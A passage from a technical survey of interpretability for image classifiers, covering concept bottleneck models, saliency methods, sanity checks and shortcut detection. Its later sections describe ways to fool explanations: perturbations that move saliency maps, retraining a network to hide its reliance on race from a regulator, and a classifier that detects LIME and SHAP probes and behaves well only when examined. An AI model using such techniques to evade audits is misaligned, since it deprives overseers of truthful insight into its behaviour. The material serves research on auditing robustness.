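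Eisenberg and colleagues object that such maps don't show how each region contributes to the class score. That is true of the maps as displayed, but if the model pools by a plain average, the class score is a sum over grid positions, and each position's contribution can be calculated much as in SEG-MIL-CBM. The maps also allow local corrections. In one case, SALF-CBM mistook a traffic light for a parking meter, and raising the values of the concepts "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that part of the picture corrected the answer.

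*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab et al., 2024) uses segmentation only to build its list of concepts. It cuts regions out of about 50 training pictures per class, groups similar ones into 2,048 clusters and treats the centre of each cluster as a concept. At test time, the model compares the CLIP vector of the whole picture with these centres, so a concept can score highly without being in the picture. For example, a concept that showed a stethoscope helped the model label one ambulance correctly.

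Prasse and colleagues tested another kind of robustness with ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects as paintings, embroidery and other renditions. Their best version's error rose from 22.2% on photographs to 44.6% on renditions, while the error of a concept model with a more general vocabulary rose from 16.4% to 55.2%. Concepts cut from the training pictures therefore transferred better, but the comparison doesn't include a plain classifier on the same CLIP features.

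### Corruptions and adversarial attacks

On CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 at five strengths, SEG-MIL-CBM had a mean error of 35.8%, compared with 39.3% for Label-Free CBM and 53.9% for Post-hoc CBM. SEG-MIL-CBM did better than Label-Free CBM on 11 corruptions, including all the noise and blur corruptions, but did worse on snow, brightness and pixelation. Eisenberg and colleagues describe these results as supplementary evidence, not as a general claim of robustness.

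The SEG-MIL-CBM experiments, including those in the appendices, did not test adversarial attacks, so the evidence for the model's robustness covers only backgrounds and corruptions. Its image network has no adversarial training, and without such training the part-based models of Sitawarin and colleagues fell to 0.0% accuracy under attack. SEG-MIL-CBM would probably do about as badly.

Plain PGD could overstate robustness, because the choice of 32 concepts, the detector's boxes and SAM's outlines are all hard decisions with no useful gradient. An adaptive attacker could hold the outlines fixed, run PGD on the pixels inside them to fool the image network, and then rerun the whole pipeline to check that the regions had not moved. Pixels outside the retained regions never reach the image network, which limits the attacker a little.

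The attacker could also target the three pretrained models. Their weights are public, so anyone can prepare a perturbation on a private copy without access to the classifier. Halmosi and colleagues showed that attacks can erase small objects from the masks of even adversarially trained segmenters, and SEG-MIL-CBM can't use a region it never receives. If the bird disappears from the example, the attention weights of the water and sky rescale to add up to 1. The scores become −1.17 for "land bird" and 2.38 for "water bird". The explanation faithfully assigns 95% of the support to the water, which would alert anyone who looked at it, but the prediction is still wrong.

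SALF-CBM gives an attacker fewer targets because it needs CLIP only during training and then runs as a single network. DCBM needs only CLIP's image encoder at test time. Both are differentiable from the pixels to the class score, so AutoAttack would work on them without changes. A fair test of SEG-MIL-CBM would have to rerun CLIP, GroundingDINO and SAM on every attacked image. The published experiments store the regions once per dataset, and reusing those regions would miss every attack on the three models that produce them.

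## What saliency maps and superpixels show about the decisive regions

A saliency method has to estimate, after a prediction, which parts of a picture mattered to an ordinary classifier, because such a classifier doesn't add up evidence region by region as SEG-MIL-CBM does. Saliency methods differ in what they measure, so two of them can mark different regions for the same prediction without either being wrong.

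### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. If $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $x$, the map is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

A saliency map gives a pixel a large value if a slight change to that pixel would change the classifier's score a lot. PGD uses nearly the same derivative to fool a classifier. The map therefore shows which pixels the score is sensitive to, and these may not be the pixels that produced the score.

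The difference matters when a score saturates. Suppose the evidence for webbed feet in a picture is $x$, and the score is the smaller of $x$ and 1. At $x = 2$, a slight change in $x$ doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is 0. But removing the feet would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually black, to the photograph:

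$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the feet get $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the whole score. In general, the values add up to the difference between the scores of the photograph and the baseline.

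Because of the factor $x - \bar{x}$, a pixel that is the same in the input and the baseline gets a value of zero, however the model uses it. With a black baseline, a tern's black cap can't appear in the map, even if the model recognises terns by it.

### Grad-CAM on two small feature maps

Pixel gradients often look like scattered specks. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed a coarser map that uses the network's last convolutional layer. Each filter in that layer produces a feature map, a small grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each place in the picture. In VGG-16, a widely used network at the time, the grid is 14 by 14.

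Let $A^k$ be feature map $k$, with $Z$ cells. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the cells of each map, uses the averages as weights, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

As an invented example, take a network with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to beaks and the second to waves:

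$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the gradients of the "gull" score with respect to these cells are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & -0.3 \\ -0.2 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their averages are $\alpha_1 = 0.4$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.2$, so the map is

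$$\max\left(0,\ 0.4\,A^1 - 0.2\,A^2\right) = \max\left(0,\ \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.2 \\ -0.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}\right) = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Enlarged to the size of the photograph, it has a bright spot at the top left, where the beak is.

The calculation leaves out the evidence against the class, here the waves, as the heatmap of SEG-MIL-CBM does. Averaging the gradients also hides where the score is sensitive. If the gradients for the beak map were 0 and 0.8 in the top row and 0.4 and 0.4 in the bottom row, they would still average 0.4 and the saliency map would be the same, but a slight change in the filter's response at the top left would not affect the score.

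Selvaraju and colleagues checked their Grad-CAM maps against occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how much the score changes. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method. A perfect match would be 1, so Grad-CAM did better but still agreed only loosely with occlusion.

### LIME and the choice of superpixels

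LIME needs no access to the network's weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the picture into superpixels and made many copies in which a random selection of them was greyed out. They ran the classifier on every copy and fitted a weighted sum that predicts its output from the superpixels left visible. If $z'$ is a list of ones (visible) and zeros (grey) and $z$ is the resulting picture, the weights $w$ minimise

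$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w_0 - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

Here $f(z)$ is the probability of the class and $D$ is the distance from the original picture, so copies that resemble the original count more. The published formula omits the constant $w_0$, but the usual software includes it. The explanation consists of a limited number of superpixels with the largest weights.

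Ribeiro and colleagues let "any standard algorithm" divide the picture, though the result can depend heavily on the division. A hypothetical classifier calls an animal a wolf with probability 0.1, plus 0.6 if any snow is visible and 0.2 if the face is visible. The table shows the weights for one photograph under three divisions, with all combinations of visible and grey superpixels counted equally.

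| Division of the picture | Weight of the snow | Weight of the face | Top superpixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the snow in one superpixel | 0.60 | 0.20 | Snow |
| Snow split into four superpixels | 0.075 each | 0.20 | Face |
| Snow and white legs in one superpixel | 0.60 for both together | 0.20 | Legs and snow |

The classifier is the same in every row. In the second row, greying out one patch of snow changes the output only if the other three are already grey, which happens in one case out of eight, so each patch gets $0.6/8 = 0.075$. The distance weighting would lower this further, because copies close to the original nearly always have some snow left. A reader who saw only the top superpixel would conclude that the classifier relies on the face. In the third row, the reader can't tell whether the legs or the snow determined the output.

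The grey filling can also affect the prediction, since a classifier that relies on a light area at the bottom of the picture might classify pale grey as snow. Some evidence does not belong to any superpixel. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no choice of superpixels could explain.

"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on simple text classifiers that relied on at most ten known words per document, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. Saliency maps are hard to test because nobody has a list of the features that an ordinary image network relies on.

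### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A map that explains a trained model should change if what the model has learned is destroyed, and this can be checked without knowing the correct map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea.

In the first test, they replaced the learned weights of a network with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down until none were left. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. After each step they recomputed the maps and measured how much they resembled the originals. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network is no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

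The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient from the score back to the image but discards negative values at every ReLU (a unit that turns negative inputs into zero). Its maps show the object crisply, and they stayed nearly the same after all the weights were randomized.

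Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomized, and the maps stayed similar if one ignored the signs of the values. With the signs included, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost at once. The factor $x - \bar{x}$ explains the visual similarity, because multiplying a picture by almost anything produces something that looks like the picture.

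Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces images much like some saliency maps. They traced the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The same units stay active throughout a uniform area, and different ones become active at an edge, even when the weights are random. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may therefore mistake a property of the photograph for a property of the model.

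### Replies to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task can decide whether a saliency method passes a sanity check. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else of interest, so even a good method may highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one. They made tasks in which the relevant region was only part of the picture's content. In one, each picture combined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it marked both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

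This shows that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the model. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mainly example maps from small tasks, and they don't dispute that the maps barely change on ordinary ImageNet pictures. For a picture of a single centred object, guided backpropagation still reveals little about what the network uses. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is too weak to rank methods, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass it when the task is well chosen.

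Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the scoring. One of the similarity measures, SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero too if the constant is small. A method that produced nothing but noise would pass with an excellent score. Plain gradients are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

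Their other argument is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the model intact. The network is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ is the upper layers. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a patch of grass, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on the grass, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after $g$ is randomised. This argument is sound for the early steps of the test, but it can't explain why guided backpropagation still gives almost the same picture at the last step, when the lower layers are random as well.

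Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test that replaced patches with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly outperformed the plain gradient and integrated gradients, nearly reversing the ranking from the randomisation test. Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but the point about noise follows from the formula.

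A third reply, about class information, comes from Gu and Tresp (2019). In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, they made a guided-backpropagation map for each object's class in photographs with several labelled objects. The maps for two classes covered nearly the same pixels, consistent with the critics' view. But the maps' average strength differed by up to 80%, a difference that disappears when software rescales each map for display.

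A difference in overall strength says nothing about location, so Gu and Tresp went a step further. They divided each map by its total and subtracted the map of one class from that of another:

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{s^k}{|s^k|} - \frac{s^m}{|s^m|}\right),$$

where $s^k$ and $s^m$ are the maps for classes $k$ and $m$, and $|s|$ is the sum of a map's values. They did this separately for red, green and blue. For example, if two pixels have values of 2 and 6 in the "dog" map and 3 and 3 in the "cat" map, the shares are 0.25 and 0.75 for "dog" and 0.5 for each pixel for "cat". The difference for "dog" is 0 at the first pixel and 0.25 at the second. Guided backpropagation does carry class information, then, but a viewer of the usual picture can't see it.

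Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer called HiT, whose saliency maps changed a great deal when its weights were randomised. Others rely on deletion and insertion tests, as Eisenberg and colleagues did for SEG-MIL-CBM. The two kinds of test can rank the same methods in opposite order, so passing one is a minimum requirement, and a high score on either does not prove that a map is faithful.

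### Shortcuts found with maps and confirmed by changing the picture

The best-known success of saliency maps is exposing a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues planted this shortcut deliberately, by training a simple classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The selection of the training pictures and the classifier's behaviour on new ones prove the shortcut without LIME.

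Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice the classifier's reliance on snow. They showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but the same students answered the same questions twice with no comparison group, so some may have thought of snow simply because they looked again.

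PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs, contains a shortcut that nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers that both recognised horses well. One was a deep network, and the other was an older type of model that summarises local image features in a Fisher vector. The researchers used LRP, which passes the class score back through the model layer by layer and divides it among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score.

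The map marked the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector model it marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Two edits showed that the Fisher vector model relied on this tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened that model's "horse" prediction and left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

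*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) suggests that in an extreme case a single test image is enough to reveal such a fault. But people can easily miss a shortcut even when they are looking at the maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that their deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the borders added to make photographs square, which for aeroplanes were mostly plain blue.

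They found it with SpRAy, a method that groups the maps of many pictures by similar layout. Among the horse pictures, it separated four patterns: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, source tags in upright photographs, and source tags in wide photographs. Among the aeroplane pictures, it revealed maps that highlighted the borders. When the researchers filled the borders differently, the network's output changed strongly, so here too an edit confirmed what the maps had suggested.

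Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses. It reached 82% accuracy on test pictures, and Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training pictures came from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Adding female doctors and male nurses to the training data raised accuracy to 90%. More varied data might have raised accuracy even if the network had no gender bias, but the original network also tended to mistake female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, which is direct evidence that it had learned the stereotype.

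For segmentation models, a saliency map is often even less informative. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues point out that a map for a segmented bus usually looks like the outline of the bus, which the model has already supplied. They instead made separate maps for single units in the network. One unit that responded to vertical bars had helped the model segment a horse, and its map highlighted the hurdle in front of the animal.

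### Backgrounds and texture

Controlled changes to images can also measure how much a classifier relies on a shortcut across a whole dataset, without a saliency map. *Noise or Signal* (2020), by Xiao and colleagues, introduced ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet images in nine broad classes with the objects separated from their backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same version, each object appears on the background of another image from its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class, so it gives no information about the label.

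The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a model relies on backgrounds. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would exaggerate this reliance, because cutting and pasting leaves traces that could confuse a model. Both versions contain such traces, so their effects cancel out. Xiao and colleagues found that models could often name the class from the background alone. By choosing the most misleading backgrounds, they could make a model misclassify up to 87.5% of pictures whose objects it had recognised correctly. More accurate models tended to depend less on backgrounds.

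A cut-out object also needs a background, which can affect the classifier's prediction just as LIME's grey patches can. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore uses three neutral backgrounds as controls: black, white, and random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, as in natural photographs. A result that holds on all three is unlikely to come from the background.

Texture is a harder case for saliency maps. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people chose one of the two classes, they chose the one that matched the shape about 96% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did so about 22% of the time. Training the same network on pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, which makes texture useless for identifying the class, raised its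 figure to about 81%.

In the image of a cat with elephant skin, the skin and the cat's outline occupy the same pixels, so a saliency map that marks the animal cannot show whether the network relied on texture or shape. The finding that networks favor texture applies less to those trained on far more data. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, described by Google researchers in 2023, followed shape in about 87% of its choices between shape and texture.

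### Maps of adversarial images

When an attack changes the prediction, the highlighted region may or may not move, depending on the attack, the saliency method and the class the map explains.

Selvaraju and colleagues added adversarial noise to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of "boxer" and "tiger cat" fell to about $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-16}$, but Grad-CAM maps for those two classes still marked the dog and the cat. The researchers regard this as robustness to adversarial noise, but the maps explain the scores of two classes that the network didn't predict, and they don't show what led it to predict "airliner". The cat still contributed to the "tiger cat" score, which was now much lower than the "airliner" score.

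Gu and Tresp compared saliency maps for the predicted class before and after three different attacks on the same kind of network. The maps looked the same with every existing method they tried. Gu and Tresp argue that such maps explain where a score comes from, while an attack succeeds by changing which score is highest. Their subtraction method explains the difference between two scores, and its maps did change. In one example, the map marked a vulture's head when the network classified the bird correctly, and its wings after an attack made the network classify it as a kite.

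To check this, they altered the pixels that each method ranked highest in the attacked pictures and counted how often the network returned to the correct answer. Their own method recovered the most accuracy, so its maps seem to mark pixels that the attack depends on. They assume that the attacker doesn't know about the method. An attacker who knew about it could try to control the map as well as the prediction.

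*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) compares two attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The first, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, moved the saliency maps for the predicted class towards the altered pixels or away from them. The second, PGD, spread out the guided-backpropagation map around the object but left the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class in the same region.

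These observations rest on small sets of example pictures and differ in some details. Gu and Tresp saw no visible change in guided backpropagation under attacks similar to PGD, while Kotyan and Vargas saw the map spread out. CIFAR-10's tiny pictures may account for some of the difference. In both studies, the map can stay on the object when an attack spreads small changes over the whole picture, so a map in the right place doesn't indicate that the prediction is right.

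### Whether maps help people find faults

Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers a map made from a picture with two objects and asked which object it depicted. The workers chose correctly 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, while guessing would give 50%. In another test, 54 workers saw maps from a stronger and a weaker network that had made the same correct prediction. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the stronger network as more reliable by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The second figure is surprisingly high for a method that fails the randomisation tests, which suggests that the workers judged partly by how convincing the map looked.

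Saliency maps helped less in later studies that gave people harder tasks. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked employees of a technology company to decide whether a classifier was fit for use. The employees relied mostly on its predicted labels and failed to identify the defective models from the maps. In 2022, Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether maps helped 1,150 people predict a classifier's output. The maps helped with a wolf-and-husky classifier that relied on the background, but not with ImageNet classes that the network tended to confuse.

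The huskies are an easy case because snow is visible, covers its own region and obviously has nothing to do with the animal. In a further study in 2022, Adebayo and colleagues examined shortcuts that are harder to identify, using models they had trained to depend on a planted artefact. Saliency maps were of little use to someone who didn't already know what to look for, especially when the artefact was a blurred background. The maps also sometimes highlighted an artefact that the model did not use, and only changing the picture or the training data would have exposed this error.

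## Attacks that change the saliency map but not the prediction

An attacker can alter an image so that the saliency map moves while the predicted class and its probability stay the same. Ordinary adversarial examples instead change the class and often leave the map where it was. Suppose a network correctly labels a tissue image malignant, and a doctor uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. An invisible change to the image could lead the doctor to biopsy the wrong spot.

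### Moving the map within a pixel budget

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, treated this as an optimisation problem. Let $I(x)$ be the saliency map of image $x$, scaled so that its values add up to 1. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and the same predicted class},$$

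where $D$ measures how much the map has changed. The choice of $D$ gives three attacks. The top-$k$ attack lowers the total saliency of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass (the average position of its pixels, weighted by saliency) as far as possible. The targeted attack raises the saliency of a region that the attacker picks. In one example it moved the map of a trailer truck to a cloud above the truck.

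Each attack takes 300 small steps, much like PGD, and keeps the most changed map among the images that still get the original class. The steps need the gradient of the map, which is itself a gradient. In a network of ReLU units this second gradient is zero almost everywhere, because the network is made of flat pieces and its gradient changes only where two pieces meet. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus, while searching:

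$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer this comes to a ReLU. They then checked that the finished images also worked against the original network.

The tests used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, the compact network SqueezeNet and three saliency methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP). They measured change in the saliency maps by the overlap between the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after the attack, and by the rank correlation over all pixels. Both measures fell much further under the top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks than under random noise of the same size. Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods.

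Random noise also had a large effect. When it changed every colour value by 8 out of 255, the average overlap fell below 30% for all three methods, though the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. Low overlap can therefore overstate how much a map has changed. The thousand pixels compared are about 2% of an ImageNet picture, and a neighbouring pixel can easily replace one on the bird's wing. The shift in the centre of mass matched the visible change better, and by that measure the mass-centre attack had the largest effect.

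Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by naming the training images that contributed most to it. On pictures of roses and sunflowers, a perturbation of size 8 left an average of only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. For one sunflower picture, the most influential images changed from sunflowers to roses, while the network became more confident in its prediction of sunflower.

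Their explanation for the fragility is the number of pixels. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score (the Hessian), a small change $\delta$ alters the gradient by about $H\delta$. For a model with a single unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, the most damaging $\delta$ changes each saliency value by the proportion

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\sum_i |w_i|.$$

The sum over pixels is the same one that makes predictions fragile. But this model can't show a change in the scaled map or in the ranking of the pixels, because every pixel's saliency changes by the same proportion. Reordering pixels takes at least two units that respond to different parts of the picture, a case that Ghorbani and colleagues treat in an appendix. Maps of CIFAR-10 pictures, which have far fewer pixels, did prove harder to change than maps of ImageNet pictures.

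### A corner in two dimensions

An invented network with two inputs shows how the gradient can turn while the prediction stays put. Let $x_1$ be the evidence for a beak and $x_2$ the evidence for a wing, and let the "gull" score be the larger of the two:

$$S = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The table gives the gradient at two nearby points, first for the original network and then for copies that replace the ReLU with softplus.

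| Beak, wing | Score | Gradient | Gradient with $\beta = 100$ | Gradient with $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.50 | 0.51 | (1, 0) | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.502, 0.498) |
| 0.50, 0.51 | 0.51 | (0, 1) | (0.27, 0.73) | (0.498, 0.502) |

The inputs differ by 0.01 and the score doesn't change, but the saliency map switches from the beak to the wing. All points with a score of 0.51 lie on a contour line with a right-angled corner at (0.51, 0.51). The gradient is perpendicular to the contour, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) explains that an ordinary attack moves an image across a decision boundary, while an attack on the map moves it along the contour. Integrated gradients doesn't prevent the switch. With a baseline of (0, 0), its map changes from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51), because the straight path to each point stays on one side of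 the corner.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can produce almost any map this way. If $h$ is the map, $h^t$ the map the attacker wants and $g$ the network's output, the attack minimises

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2.$$

The first term moves the map towards the target, the second keeps the output fixed, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. In one example, a manipulated photograph of a dog produced the map of a cat. In another, the map showed the text "this explanation was manipulated".

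The attack was tested on 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods, including LRP, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. The predicted class never changed, and the vector of class probabilities typically moved by about 0.001. The altered photographs looked nearly the same as the originals, but the attack sets no fixed limit on the change to each pixel, so it is hard to compare with attacks limited to 8/255.

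They trace the weakness to curvature, the rate at which the direction perpendicular to the contour turns as one moves along it. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at point $p$, scaled to length 1. For a network with softplus units,

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p,p_0),$$

where $d$ is the distance along the contour, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby and $C$ depends on the weights. A ReLU network has sharp corners, where the curvature is infinite and the bound gives no protection. A small $\beta$ rounds them off.

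Dombrowski and colleagues therefore leave the classifier unchanged and compute the map from a copy of the network that has softplus units with $\beta$ around 1, as in the last column of the table. The smoothed maps of manipulated images looked like the original maps again. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps came less close to their targets, and some needed more visible changes to the image. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, gave about the same protection but needs 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

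The theorem guarantees little for a deep network, because $C$ grows with the product of the layers' weights and can be enormous. The smoothed map also describes a different function from the one that made the prediction. This is an improvement in the example, where removing the beak lowers the score only from 0.51 to 0.50, so a map that attributes the prediction entirely to the beak is misleading. It may not be an improvement in deep networks. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that as $\beta$ shrinks, gradient maps come to resemble those of guided backpropagation, which hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. Smoothed maps may therefore be more stable partly because they depend less on the model. Running the randomisation test on them would show whether this is so.

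### Changing the network instead of the picture

The owner of a network can fool the maps of every picture at once by adjusting the weights. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer whose model relies on race and who would rather hide this from a regulator than fix it. The developer continues training with the loss

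$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{fool}},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ keeps the predictions accurate and $L_{\text{fool}}$ penalises the network for producing its old maps. Location fooling makes every map highlight the same region, such as the picture's frame. Two other versions lower the values of the pixels that used to rank highest or move the centre of mass. A fourth swaps the maps of two classes, so that the map for "African elephant" marks a fire engine in the same picture.

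The table shows the percentage of test pictures on which the manipulation counted as a success. Heo and colleagues set the success thresholds themselves.

| Manipulation | Saliency method | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Location | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Highest-ranked pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Highest-ranked pixels | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
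| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Centre of mass | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Swap (elephant map) | Grad-CAM | 1.0 | 76.0 | 4.0 |
| Swap (elephant map) | LRP | 94.5 | 34.0 | 0.0 |

Hiding evidence in a saliency map seems easier than adding false evidence, which failed on DenseNet-121. The manipulated networks' ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the new training had changed which pixels the networks used, in which case the new maps would be correct. They ran a version of the deletion test on 10,000 pictures, with one network and one kind of manipulation. When they disturbed pixels in the order given by the original network's maps, the manipulated network's output fell almost exactly as the original's had. When they used the manipulated network's own maps, the output fell more slowly than with a random order. So the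 manipulated network still relied on the old evidence, but its new maps highlighted other pixels.

The manipulation is hard to spot from the weights, since adding random noise to them affected the original and manipulated networks in much the same way. It also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which kept its accuracy under attack. SmoothGrad was harder to fool, as a convincing result reduced top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures with the correct class among the five highest scores) by about 10 points. An auditor might detect the manipulation by comparing several saliency methods, since location fooling aimed at LRP on VGG19 succeeded for 87.5% of LRP maps but only 0.8% of Grad-CAM maps. A developer who expected this comparison could add a penalty for each method.

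*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why a model can stay accurate while its saliency maps change. Real photographs fill only a thin sheet, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. By a theorem of differential geometry, a function defined on such a sheet can be extended to the whole space with any slopes in the directions that leave the sheet. For example, suppose every photograph in a collection has a black pixel in one corner, with value $x_2 = 0$, and let $x_1$ be the value of another pixel. The scores $x_1$ and $x_1 + 1000\,x_2$ are then equal on every photograph, but the gradient of the second is a thousand times larger at the corner pixel than at the other, so its saliency map shows almost nothing but the corner pixel.

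### Hiding a rule from LIME and SHAP

LIME never looks at the weights, so one might expect it to be safer. It does depend on altered copies of the input, and these are often easy to recognise. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that behaves well only when it is being examined:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

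Here $f$ is a biased rule and $\psi$ an unbiased one. SHAP, the other method Slack and colleagues attacked, also fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered copies, but takes its weighting from game theory. They generated altered copies of their own data and trained a standard classifier, a random forest of 100 trees, to tell real inputs from altered ones.

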